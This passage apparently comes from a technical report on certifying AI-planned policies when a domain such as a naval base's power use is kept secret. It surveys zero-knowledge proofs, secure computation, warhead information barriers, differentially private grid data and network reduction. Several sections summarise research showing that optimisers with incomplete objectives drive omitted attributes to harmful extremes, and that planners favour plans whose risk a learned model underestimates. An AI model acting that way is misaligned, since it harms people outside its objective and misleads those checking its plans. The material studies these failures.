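
Luo and colleagues' program checked refutations for Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. For a harder set of programs that calculate with decimals, it took between 3 minutes and just over 3 hours, and it ran out of memory on a refutation with 600,000 steps. The city would learn only the refutation's length and its width, meaning the largest number of facts in any line. Revealing the width makes the check faster, and a version that hid it could not handle the drivers, whose formulas had more than 150,000 variables.

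Their method hides the reasoning but assumes that both sides can see the rules, which a naval base would need to keep secret. The same is true of zkPi, which Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented in 2024. It works with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so it covers almost any kind of mathematical argument. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, which announced a US National Security Agency prize, zkPi proved 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematics library, with a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem.

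Hiding the rules as well is harder than it looks. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, point out that a dishonest prover could then forge them. The navy might slip two contradictory rules into its hidden model, such as "the fleet is in port" and "the fleet is away". Anything follows from a contradiction, so the navy could "prove" any limit it liked. Shen and colleagues prevent this by adding three checks to the refutation:

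- the public part of the formula is the one that both sides agreed on;
- the hidden part is consistent by itself;
- the hidden part mentions nothing from the public part except at the connections between them.

These checks catch contradictions but not omissions. A model that leaves out the nights when the fleet is in port is perfectly consistent.

Shen and colleagues designed their method for a company that wants to sell a chip design without showing it first. The buyer learns that the secret circuit meets a public specification, along with the size of the proof and roughly how many logic gates the circuit has. Checking time rises steeply with the size of the circuit, from 53 seconds for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers to 7 minutes for a 5-bit multiplier and 69 minutes for a 6-bit multiplier. A faster version checked the 6-bit multiplier in 24 minutes but revealed more about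 the structure of the proof. These circuits also have no memory, whereas the navy's promise of "at most one surge" depends on what has already happened that night.

Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, handle systems with memory. ARIA helped to fund their work through Safeguarded AI, and it produces the kind of certificate that Ammann's thesis asks for. In the simpler of their two schemes, a proof that the base never exceeds 30 megawatts would go roughly as follows:

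1. The navy publishes a list of conceivable states of the base, with the load in each.
2. It publishes a certificate that divides them into states that may occur and states that never do. Every state above 30 megawatts is in the "never" group.
3. Anyone can now list what would break the certificate, namely a start in the "never" group or a step into it from the other group.
4. The navy proves that its committed model contains no such start and no such step.

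The real starting states and the real steps between permitted states, which could show how ships come and go, stay secret. But the list of states and the certificate are public, and they can reveal a lot. To prove that something eventually happens, the certificate must include a countdown. If the navy wanted to prove that the load always falls again after a busy period, it would have to publish, for each state, an upper limit on how many more hours the load could stay high. Berrang and colleagues leave the user to choose a specification and a certificate that don't reveal the system, and they describe a systematic way of doing so as an open problem.

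Their other scheme describes the system using rules with linear conditions, such as "if the load is below 20, it may rise by 5". It proves that a forbidden step is impossible by adding up inequalities until they contradict each other. If the city draws at most 80 megawatts, the base at most 30 and the chargers at most 10, the total is at most 120, so it can't be 121. The navy can prove in zero knowledge that such a sum works, without showing its base's figures. This scheme doesn't have to list every state, so it scales to much larger systems.

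| Prototype | What stays secret | Large case that it completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | the proof | a refutation with 481,000 steps | 32 minutes |
| zkPi | the proof | single Lean theorems | up to 4.5 minutes each |
| Shen and colleagues | the circuit and the proof | a 6-bit multiplier, 667,234 steps | 69 minutes |
| Berrang and colleagues, listed states | starting states and steps | about 3,600 states | 1 minute to prove, after 34 minutes of preparation |
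| Berrang and colleagues, linear rules | the numbers in the rules | about 2 million states | 25 minutes to prove, 3 to check |

The number of proofs required can be an obstacle, as well as the number of states. The scheme with linear rules ran out of memory on a scheduling system with only about 1,200 states, because that system required more than 38,000 separate small proofs. Ordinary model checkers, which have full access to the system, could already handle some systems with 10²⁰ states in 1990.

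Even so, a declared interface may be small enough. Suppose the navy's model distinguishes 100 arrangements of ships, ten hours of the night, whether the base has used its one surge, and whether it has given notice. That makes 100 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 states, close to the limit of the scheme that lists every state. The navy could prove "at most one surge, with notice before it" this way because it is a claim about what never happens. The city could then calculate the 1.4% risk itself. These schemes can't yet prove declarations about probabilities or continuous physics, such as how fast a voltage swing dies away. Berrang and colleagues leave both to future work.

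Rivals would also have to agree on how to set up the system. Both of Berrang and colleagues' schemes rely on public parameters that somebody generates from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. The usual remedy is for every party to contribute to the number, so that they would all have to collude to forge a proof.

### When both sides have secrets

The city may also have secrets to protect, such as the content of its tests. Harack, a researcher on AI governance, notes in *AI Verification* (2026) that a party that knows exactly what a test contains can prepare for it instead of following the rule behind it. Secure multi-party computation addresses this problem by letting several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets while each learns only the result. In 2020 Samuel Judson and colleagues applied it to model checking. One party holds the model,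 the other holds the specification, and they learn whether the model satisfies the specification without either showing the other what it holds.

Satellite operators offer a closer precedent for a shared world model. They often treat their precise orbits as confidential, yet they need to know when two satellites might collide. Brett Hemenway and colleagues published a protocol in 2016 that lets two operators calculate the probability of a collision without revealing their orbits to each other. Each operator has a good reason to enter its true orbit, because a false one would produce a useless warning and put its own satellite at risk. A navy has a similar reason to be honest if an overload would black out the base along with the hospital, but it has less reason if the base has its own generators.

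Similar protocols can check a system while it runs. *Privacy-preserving runtime verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes one in which the monitor learns only whether the system meets a specification that both sides know. A second protocol also hides the specification from the system's owner. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) applies such methods to data from physical machines, such as the speed of an aircraft engine. In the port city, these methods could keep the readings from the navy's cable private.

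Trusted hardware can do the same job faster. Confidential computing uses special chips to run an agreed program on data that even the computer's operator can't read. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a system in which each side inspects the code before it runs on everyone's private data. Such a system could run an ordinary model checker on the navy's full model, without the size limits of zero-knowledge proofs. But Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current chips to withstand a determined attack by a great power. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where commitments would confirm that the data brought in are the originals.

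### Tying the sealed model to the real base

All of these methods check only what the navy puts into them. If the navy commits to a model of a smaller base, it can truthfully prove that the model never exceeds 30 megawatts, even if the real base draws more than that and blacks out the hospital. Ammann recognises the general problem, writing that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to trust that it is about the system in question and not some other system.

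In Shen and colleagues' scheme, a chip buyer can close this gap because the seller eventually hands over the design and the buyer compares it with the commitment. The navy will never hand over its base for such a comparison, so the city needs other physical evidence.

Spot inspections are one option. Suppose the navy commits separately to the maximum load of each of 200 pieces of equipment. Inspectors pick 20 at random, and the navy opens those commitments and lets the inspectors measure the equipment. If ten of the 200 entries are false, the inspectors have a 66% chance of picking at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%, and that entry could hide a very large load. Each inspection also reveals a piece of equipment, and a sample from the navy's list can't include equipment that the navy left off it.

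In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate these two tasks for AI treaties, where inspectors have to check both that declared uses of AI chips are as described and that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation. For a naval base, whistleblowers and intelligence would be the main protection against a second cable that the navy had not declared.

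A meter on the known cable is more useful for a base than for most hidden domains. The declaration is about the load on that cable, so the meter can check it directly, whatever the navy's model contains. The meter can also help test the model. If it gives its signed readings only to the navy, the navy can try to prove in zero knowledge that its committed model allows them. A failure would show that the model is wrong, but years of success wouldn't show that it is right, since the base may never have been through a crisis in that time. The meter detects a breach only once it has begun, while the proof from the model covers conditions that haven't yet occurred, provided that the model is accurate.

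Both sides still have to trust the meter, and arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation would reveal its design. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed *information barriers*. In these, an instrument inside a sealed enclosure takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a red or green light. The warhead's owner worries that the instrument might secretly store the measurement, while the inspectors worry that it might contain a hidden switch that turns the light green.

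In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an instrument that checks whether a warhead is genuine without ever recording its design. The owner secretly loads each detector in a grid with a starting count, and neutrons then pass through the warhead into the grid. The starting counts are chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring all the detectors to the same expected total. The inspectors then see a flat pattern that contains no information about the design, whereas an altered warhead produces an uneven one. The inspectors decide at random which loaded detectors to use with which object, so the owner can't adjust the counts to suit a fake.

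This method compares an object with a reference that the inspectors already believe is genuine. It suits warheads, which come in batches, but the naval base has no second copy to serve as a reference. The red and green lights are easier to adapt to the base, because the meter on the cable only has to show whether the navy has kept to its declared limit.

Building the meter would still leave a political problem. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post about similar devices for auditing AI companies, argues that two parties always have to agree on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong. In the port city, a meter that wrongly showed red could cut the city's bus service or start a diplomatic dispute, and the navy might be unable to prove its innocence without releasing the readings.

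### What a verdict gives away

Suppose all of this works, but the navy hasn't yet declared a limit and lets the city test any limit it likes. The city knows only that the cable can carry 50 megawatts. It asks whether the load always stays at or below 25, and the answer is no. It then asks about 38 (yes), 32 (yes), 29 (no), 31 (yes) and 30 (yes). After six answers, the city knows that the base's peak load is above 29 megawatts and no higher than 30. Each answer halves the range, so for a larger base, ten answers can narrow a range of 1,024 megawatts to 1.

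Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this. Each proof revealed only whether a statement was true, and the truth of the statements was enough.

The city might run such a search without intending to. It has 40 megawatts to spare at the evening peak, so a policy that charges buses at 15 megawatts passes only if the base never draws more than 25. An automated search for the best policy would try many charging rates, and each trial would test a different limit on the base's draw. A rival could also learn the limit from the policy the city adopts. If the city charges at exactly 10 megawatts every evening, a rival who sees this and knows the substation's capacity and the city's own demand can infer that the base's limit is 30.

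*Counterexample-guided refinement* leaks even more. This standard cycle replays a suspicious run on the full system and, if the alarm was false, splits the merged states that caused it. The checking program therefore requests detail only about the parts of the base that affect the outcome, so its requests reveal which parts those are.

Suppose the blurred model allows the base to draw up to 30 megawatts at any hour, and the city wants to charge at 25. The program finds a blackout at eight in the evening, with the base at full load. The navy replies that this can't happen, because the base never draws more than 15 megawatts at that hour. The program then finds a blackout at nine, and so on through the night. By the end, the navy has disclosed the hours when its load is low. If it replies that a run is possible, it has confirmed a sequence of events that blacks out the hospital, which an attacker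 could use as a plan.

The navy could refine the interface in private and publish only the final version, with a zero-knowledge proof that its committed model satisfies it. Outsiders would see every detail in the final interface but not the failed attempts. To limit what they learn, the navy could look for a version that discloses less, or refuse to certify the policy.

A declared interface also keeps the leak from growing as the city checks more policies. Once the navy has proved that the load never exceeds 30 megawatts, the city can check any number of charging policies against that limit without asking the navy anything. Testing each policy against the sealed model gives more accurate verdicts, but every verdict can reveal something new.

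When the parties need to ask questions, they can reduce what the answers reveal by agreeing on the questions in advance. Ten limits chosen beforehand divide a range of 1,024 megawatts into eleven intervals, each about 93 megawatts wide if evenly spaced, whereas choosing each limit after seeing the previous answer can narrow the range to a single megawatt. Fixed questions are less useful when the AI system or the city changes and a new policy depends on something nobody thought to ask about. They also conflict with secret specifications, because the navy can't confirm that a question is on the agreed list if it can't see it. The city might have to prove, again in zero knowledge, that its secret question comes from the list.

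Asking the same question repeatedly can also leak information if the answer depends on current data. A nightly report on whether the load stayed below 10 megawatts would show when the base is busy. An alarm that sounds only if the load exceeds the declared 30 megawatts reveals nothing new as long as the navy keeps its promise.

The navy could also limit the number of questions. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight cases, so they could narrow a range of 1,024 megawatts to 128. The limit would have to cover every country that might share its answers and last as long as the secret matters. A city that had used up its questions could certify a new policy only from facts it had already established.

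Adding noise to the answers is risky because a random error that turns a "no" into a "yes" could approve an unsafe policy. A safer method adds a random margin to the base's peak before each test, such as a whole number of megawatts from 0 to 10, so any policy that passes is still safe. But if the navy draws a new margin each time, a rival can find the true peak by repeating the questions. A limit of 29 never passes, while a limit of 30 passes one time in eleven, so 50 attempts at each would reveal the peak with more than 99% probability. The navy therefore has to draw the margin once and keep it. A rival who finds the padded peak then knows the true one only to within a range of 10 megawatts. The margin reduces the city's charging by an average of 5 megawatts, half of what it could otherwise have at the evening peak.

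*Differential privacy*, the standard mathematical guarantee for noisy answers, is hard to combine with proofs of safety. Its strict form requires that any answer possible for one value of the secret also be possible, with similar odds, for neighbouring values. If a policy could pass when the base's peak is 30 megawatts, it must have some chance of passing at 31, at 32 and so on, including at values where it is unsafe. To meet the strict guarantee, a test that never approves an unsafe policy must therefore reject every policy that would be unsafe at some possible value of the secret. The parties could instead accept a small chance of a false pass and count it towards the permitted risk. If a false pass meant that the base might do anything, the port city could accept the same chance of one as of a false declaration, about 0.7%.

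## Experiments with omitted features and blurred infrastructure data

An owner who doesn't want to use cryptography can leave details out of the shared model or publish altered figures. Researchers have tested both in computer experiments. In some, a planning program works from a model with details missing. In others, the owner of a simulated power grid publishes altered data, and the researchers check how well the altered grid can substitute for the real one.

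### Objectives that leave something out

Training gives an AI system no reason to protect a naval base that its model omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. An AI system's objective counts only some of them, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't score any higher. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little and use the freed resources for something that counts.

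Sometimes the lowest possible value is harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the total value to people falls below any level one cares to name:

1. People always prefer more of each attribute.
2. All the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
3. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the named level.
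4. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The third condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objectives need not lead to bad outcomes. It holds, for example, when the values of the attributes and the resources they require simply add up, increasing any attribute always takes some resources, and the benefit of putting more resources into any one attribute shrinks towards zero.

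An invented example has two attributes, the port city's bus service x and the reliability of the base's power supply y, both measured in points above or below normal. A shared maintenance budget limits x + y to at most 4. People's loss is 2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ, so each extra point on an attribute halves the loss from it. The AI system's objective includes only bus service.

| Bus service (x) | Base's supply (y) | Total loss |
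|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | 64.00 |

The loss halves at first, so early trials would look successful. It then grows without limit unless something stops the base's supply from getting worse. If a visible device kept y from falling below 0, the final loss would be 1.06, the same as at the start. If the base had its own generators and maintenance crew, the second condition would fail and the city could safely omit the base.

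Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these the objective includes.

The theorem is about what an AI system maximises, whereas a specification limits what its policy may do. The theorem still matters for certified policies, because developers will look for the highest-scoring policy among those that meet the specification. If neither the score nor the specification covers the base, the policy they choose can harm the base in exchange for a higher score.

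Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the AI system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in its score is a real gain. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the time. The second remedy works only if the system never lowers an omitted attribute without getting something in return, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Both remedies require someone to watch the omitted attributes. In a hidden domain only the owner can do that, so the navy would have to report when its supply was getting worse.

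An objective can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an AI system that gets a small reward for a step on the way to its goal. Even if that reward is only a twentieth of the goal's reward, the system may stay at the intermediate step forever, because reaching the goal would bring a very long wait. An altered model that is close to the truth can therefore still lead to very different behaviour.

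### Planning with details missing

One cautious approach is to leave alone anything that might matter. Zhang, Durfee and Singh tried this in their 2018 paper *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, using a simulated robot that has to turn off a switch. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet, and other paths require moving boxes that may contain something fragile. Only the user knows what is in the boxes. The robot treats every object it is unsure about as locked and looks for the best path that changes none of them. If that path is slow or doesn't exist, it can ask the user about a few objects.

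The program first works out which objects the robot might want to change under any of the user's possible answers. In the example, these are the carpet, two boxes and one door, so it never needs to ask about a third box or another door. It then picks the questions that leave the least regret in the worst case. It ran faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best existing rule of thumb.

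The user is much like the owner of a hidden domain, but has no reason to withhold an answer. The robot also has a complete model of how its actions change each object, and lacks only the user's opinion of those changes. Like a training penalty for unproven actions, this rule works for a domain included as a black box but not for one left out of the model, because then there is no object to lock.

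In a follow-up, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the program asks as few questions as possible to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. If none exists, the AI system stops.

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies models that omit unlikely outcomes to save computing time. In one example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when moving fast and a 2% chance when moving slowly. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out sliding, so the robot has no reason to slow down. If it does slide, it has to work out a new plan while in traffic.

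Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested a mixed model on a racetrack problem, a sailing problem and the problem of charging an electric car, using real data from a university campus. In the charging problem, the car can buy or sell electricity while parked, but its owner may leave early. The chance that the owner announces a departure in any half hour is at most 20%, so a model that keeps only the most likely outcome never includes a departure, and the car may sell power that it will soon need. The mixed model uses all the outcomes wherever the chance of reaching a risky state is at least 25%, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. Over 100 trials, they compared it with one model that always kept a single outcome and another that always kept two. The mixed model greatly reduced the number of times the program had to replan in a risky state, without slowing the planning.

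They also found that extra detail helps most in the states that *lead to* a risky state, rather than in the risky state itself. This is encouraging for owners, because some of the most important detail may lie on the visible side of the boundary. But Saisubramanian and Zilberstein knew where to add detail because they had the full model and a list of features that marked the risky states. If a domain is hidden, only its owner could make that list.

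Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, dropped the assumption that the designer knows the side effects in advance. Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug, because its model contains nothing about rugs. They propose two methods:

- **Learning from feedback.** The robot learns a penalty for the damage from people's guidance or its own exploration. The user sets how much performance it may give up to avoid the damage, since a little dirt may be better than a tenfold delay.
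- **Changing the surroundings.** The robot shares samples of its planned movements. A person who knows about the rug then rearranges the room so that those movements do less harm.

The robot can learn from feedback only if its model can represent the rug. A person who knows about the rug can teach the robot without any damage by approving its actions or demonstrating a better route, but a robot that learns by exploring has to damage the rug first. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their work to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which would exclude a hospital blackout.

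Changing the surroundings suits a hidden domain better, because most of the information goes from the AI system to the domain's owner. The navy could study the city's planned charging schedules and install its own batteries to cover the worst hours, without explaining why. The city would have to trust that the navy had done enough. The method also protects only owners who can afford the changes.

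### Errors that planners seek out

Developers increasingly train world models on data instead of writing them by hand, and trained models make unintended errors. Planning makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose twenty charging plans all have a true blackout risk of 3%. A model predicts 3% for eighteen of them, 5% for one and 1% for the last. Its average error is zero, but a planner seeking the lowest risk will choose the plan with the 1% prediction, which will be accepted under a 2% limit despite its true risk of 3%.

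The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. It also points out that a model can contain enough information to perform a task but too little to perform it safely. Some systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, learn only what helps them predict rewards and choose moves. Such a model may fail to distinguish a situation where an action is safe from one where it is dangerous. In the warehouse example from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, the robot chooses the route with the unseen forklifts because it is a shortcut with a high reward.

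Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured how quickly learned models drift from the truth. They wrote three small simulated worlds with known rules, including a hospital queue and a software project. In one approach, a language model predicted each state from the previous one. In the other, a language model wrote the rules as a program, which the researchers accepted only if it ran without breaking stated conditions.

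| Test | Accepted program | Learned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step predictions with no errors | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 (language model) |
| Correct answers on states far outside the usual range | 100% | 0% (small neural network trained on 10,000 examples) |

In the software-project world, the language model made its first error after 2.3 steps on average. The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's leading systems, so the failure rate is probably out of date. Several of the researchers, including Schwoebel, also work for Quome, which develops the software they tested.

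The result supports davidad's proposal to write a shared model as code that people can inspect. But passing the checks doesn't prove that the rules are right. When the weaker language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none handled every case correctly. Like the consistency checks on sealed models, these checks can't detect an omitted naval base.

### Altered power-grid data

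Instead of omitting a domain, an owner can publish altered data about it, usually with differential privacy, which here protects each item in a data set. Two data sets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one item by at most α. A random procedure A has ε-differential privacy if, for neighbouring data sets and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O].

With ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one neighbour as for the other, so the output does little to help tell them apart. The usual method is to add random noise with an average size of α/ε. The privacy losses of several releases add up, but processing the noisy figures causes no further loss if it doesn't use the secret data.

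Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*, used this approach to hide the electrical properties of power lines and transformers. These properties determine how power divides between routes, and an attacker could use them to find the most damaging lines to cut. Their method has three steps:

1. Add noise to each line's conductance, which measures how easily current flows, and adjust a related property, susceptance, to match.
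2. Calculate a noisy average for the lines at each voltage level.
3. Find the line values closest to the noisy ones that stay near those averages and let the grid meet demand within its operating limits, at a cost within a chosen percentage of the real cost.

The third step makes the data usable. With noise alone, none of the 100 altered versions of each of four test grids could operate at the two highest settings of α, but after the third step, all but one could.

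The method hides only part of the grid's data. It does not change the grid's map, the demand at each point or the capacity of each line, so a rival could read the naval base's demand directly from the published data. Fioretto and colleagues leave hiding demand and generators to future work.

The altered grid's cost had to be within 1% or 10% of the real grid's, but this limit applied to one workable way of running the grid, which may not be the cheapest. When run the cheapest way, the altered grid often cost less than the real one, so the altered data tended to understate the real cost.

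Fioretto and colleagues then simulated an attacker who cuts the 5%, 10% or 15% of lines that carry the most power. The attacker chose the lines using the altered data, but the researchers measured the damage on the real grid. When the attacker had the real data instead, the operator could restore almost none of the demand after losing 5% of the lines in a 39-node grid, or 10% in a 118-node grid. Attacks planned on the altered data did much less damage, and with enough noise they did little more than cutting lines at random.

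This protection weakened when the altered grid had to be realistic in more conditions. Fioretto and colleagues varied demand between 80% and 110% of its original level over 31 time steps, and required the altered grid's costs to closely match the original's at several of them. When they required a match at seven or more steps, attackers with the altered data chose, on average, up to 90% of the same lines as attackers with the real data. The formal privacy guarantee stayed the same because the operator had added noise only once. That guarantee makes a line's exact properties hard to determine, but it doesn't ensure that the most important lines stay hidden.

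A certificate makes this conflict worse because it has to hold under every condition the specification covers. The more of those conditions the altered grid reproduces, the more useful it is to an attacker.

### Why realistic costs don't guarantee safe limits

Two grids can have the same cost but different safety limits. Suppose power reaches the port city by two routes, each able to carry 60 megawatts. Route A carries two thirds of the power in the real grid and half in the altered grid. One power station supplies all the power, so the cost is the same in both grids if line losses are negligible.

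| Total load | Altered grid (A / B) | Real grid (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 40 / 40 | 53 / 27 |
| 110 MW | 55 / 55 | 73 / 37 (A overloaded) |

At 80 megawatts, both grids are within their limits. An AI system's plan to add 30 megawatts of bus charging would pass a check on the altered grid but overload the real one. Fioretto and colleagues' third step wouldn't catch this, because it ensures only that the altered grid respects its own limits, not that a plan made for it is safe on the real grid.

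In later work on hiding demand, *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2025) considers a related problem, an attacker who falsifies demand readings so that the operator runs the grid badly. On a five-node grid, changing readings by up to 5% raised the cost from $88,200 to $92,500 with the real demand, and from $87,400 to $92,400 with demand altered by the standard method. Wu and Dvorkin conclude that such attacks work as well on altered data as on real data. Their figures support this for the three smaller grids, but on the largest, with 118 nodes, the attack raised costs by 6.5% with the real demand and only 1.8% with the altered demand.

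Their remedy is to choose altered demand figures on which the attacker gains nothing. In the five-node grid, this reduced the extra cost of a 5% attack to zero. But by their formulas, this is the cost on the altered grid, and unlike Fioretto and colleagues, they don't report what the attack would do to the real one. This remedy could be harmful for a certificate because it deliberately makes the grid look less vulnerable than it is. A policy could be "safe" on the published data because the owner had removed the weakness that makes it unsafe on the real grid.

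The newest extension, *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2026), covers how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. Wu and Dvorkin first recover all four line values of a five-node grid from a reduced version, showing that simplifying a grid may not hide it. Their method therefore adds noise to the line values and to each generator's inertia and damping, which resist changes in frequency. It then reduces the grid and adjusts the noisy values until the model reproduces a public record of one past disturbance.

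Researchers made 100 altered models of a 30-node grid at each of three privacy levels and tested them on ten new disturbances. At the strictest level, the altered models' frequency differed from the real one by about 0.012 hertz with noise alone and about 0.004 hertz after the adjustment. The match was worst for disturbances unlike the one in the public record.

These differences are averages over 30 seconds and ten events. A grid's protective equipment reacts to the lowest frequency the grid reaches, and the error in that value could be larger in another event. An operator who needs a model for research can accept that, but certification requires a bound on the largest error.

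The parties could try to turn the noisy values into such a bound by allowing for every plausible error, but noise that hides a value well also prevents a tight bound on it. In the same experiment, each generator's true inertia was 10 units, and the noise averaged 6 units in size at the strictest privacy level. To be 99.9% sure of including the true value of just one generator, the parties would have to allow about 41 units on either side of the noisy figure. Wu and Dvorkin consider only values between 1 and 40 possible, so the noisy figure would typically rule out almost nothing. At the weakest privacy level, the margin would still be about 10 units, as large as the true value.

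An earlier method keeps the safety limits by leaving the real data with the operator. Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Optimal Power Flow for Distribution Grids*, wanted to stop anyone with access to a grid's voltages and currents from working out each customer's electricity use. Their method plans how the grid will respond to added noise, rather than adding noise to a finished plan, and uses "chance constraints", which require the grid to stay within its limits with at least a chosen probability. The operator can check those limits because it knows the true demand. This suggests having the owner of a hidden domain calculate safe limits privately and publish those, as with a declared interface, rather than publish an imitation of the domain for others to analyse.

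### Experiments with rival owners

In each of these experiments, researchers who knew the whole system decided what to withhold from a program or a simulated attacker. The grids were standard test cases that contained nothing secret. Nobody had to negotiate over what to disclose or had a reason to lie. The attackers were also weaker than a hostile state, which could combine the published data with satellite images, stolen documents and years of observation.

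Researchers could test more of the problem without involving governments. They could divide a simulated grid among several teams with conflicting goals and let each team decide what to declare about its own part. A planner would then search for the most useful policy that passes in the shared model, and a referee with the full model would run that policy. The referee could count how often a certified policy causes a blackout and measure how much useful work the secrecy prevents. Meanwhile, each team would try to guess what the others have hidden. Rewarding teams for the secrets they keep as well as for the power they receive would give them a reason to understate their risks.

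## Power grids run on incomplete models of their neighbours

Grid operators have worked for decades with only partial information about neighbouring networks. In 2011 the grid of western North America had 53 transmission operators, according to the staff report on that year's Pacific Southwest blackout (FERC and NERC, 2012). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is a US regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that operators have to meet. Those standards require the grid to withstand the loss of any single line, transformer or generator without a cascade of failures. Operators check this with simulations rather than proofs, but the check serves much the same purpose as a certificate. Losing a line in one network can overload equipment in the next, so each operator's model also has to include some information about its neighbours.

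### Reducing a network to its boundary

Network reduction removes the nodes that an operator doesn't want to model, or isn't allowed to see, and keeps those at the boundary. A node is a point where lines meet. Let V be the list of voltages at the nodes, and I the list of currents that enter the network there, counted as negative where customers draw current. Then

I = YV,

where the matrix Y describes the lines. Each diagonal entry is the total conductance of the lines at one node, and each other entry is minus the conductance of the line between two nodes. Sorting the nodes into kept and hidden ones splits Y into blocks: K for the kept nodes, H for the hidden nodes and C for the lines between the two groups. If no current enters or leaves at the hidden nodes, one can solve for their voltages and substitute the result. This leaves a smaller network with the matrix

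Y′ = K − C H⁻¹ Cᵀ.

Engineers call this Kron reduction. *Kron Reduction of Graphs with Applications to Electrical Networks* (2011) explains that the result still describes a network of lines.

Suppose two boundary nodes, A and B, connect only through a hidden node, and both lines have conductance 1. K then has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, both entries of C are −1, and H is 2. Every entry of C H⁻¹ Cᵀ is 0.5, so Y′ has 0.5 on its diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, which is the matrix of a single line from A to B with conductance 0.5. If the voltages at A and B differ by 0.6, a current of 0.3 flows in both the full and the reduced network, and no measurement at A or B could distinguish the two networks.

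Suppose a relay, an automatic protective switch, disconnects one of the hidden lines when its current exceeds 0.4. At a voltage difference of 1, the reduced model gives a current of 0.5, but the real current is zero because the line has tripped. Power then flows along other routes, where it may overload something else. The reduced model is therefore unsound for any specification that depends on the connection staying up, even though it gives every flow correctly until the line trips.

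The hidden line's owner can repair the model by declaring that the connection carries at most 0.4. In a larger network, the vulnerable line may be several nodes from the boundary, but its current is still a weighted sum of the boundary voltages plus a contribution from hidden demand. The owner could therefore turn each relay setting into an inequality for the neighbours to check. Publishing many of these inequalities would gradually reveal the network.

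Hidden nodes usually do have customers and generators. *Feature- and Structure-Preserving Network Reduction for Large-Scale Transmission Grids* (2019) describes a widely used method, the Ward equivalent, which eliminates the outside nodes and joins the boundary nodes with artificial lines. It must also move the hidden demand to the boundary to keep the flows right. If the hidden node in the example draws a current of 0.2, A and B must each supply an extra 0.1. The relay then trips at a voltage difference of just over 0.6 instead of 0.8. A limit stated as a voltage difference is therefore valid only for the demand its owner assumed. *A Community Impact-Centered Network Reduction Method for Power Systems Resilience Planning* (2026) notes that ignoring the hidden currents makes the reduced network smaller but introduces errors in its currents and voltages.

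A reduced grid model can match the full one very closely when the data is accurate. In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), AI agents reduced a synthetic 2,000-node Texas grid to 21 nodes around a single connection point for one set of tests. The short-circuit level at that point, a measure of how much power would flow into a fault, differed from the full network's by 0.1%. The blackouts of the past 15 years had more to do with missing or outdated data, and with equipment that disconnected itself.

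### Arizona and Southern California, 2011

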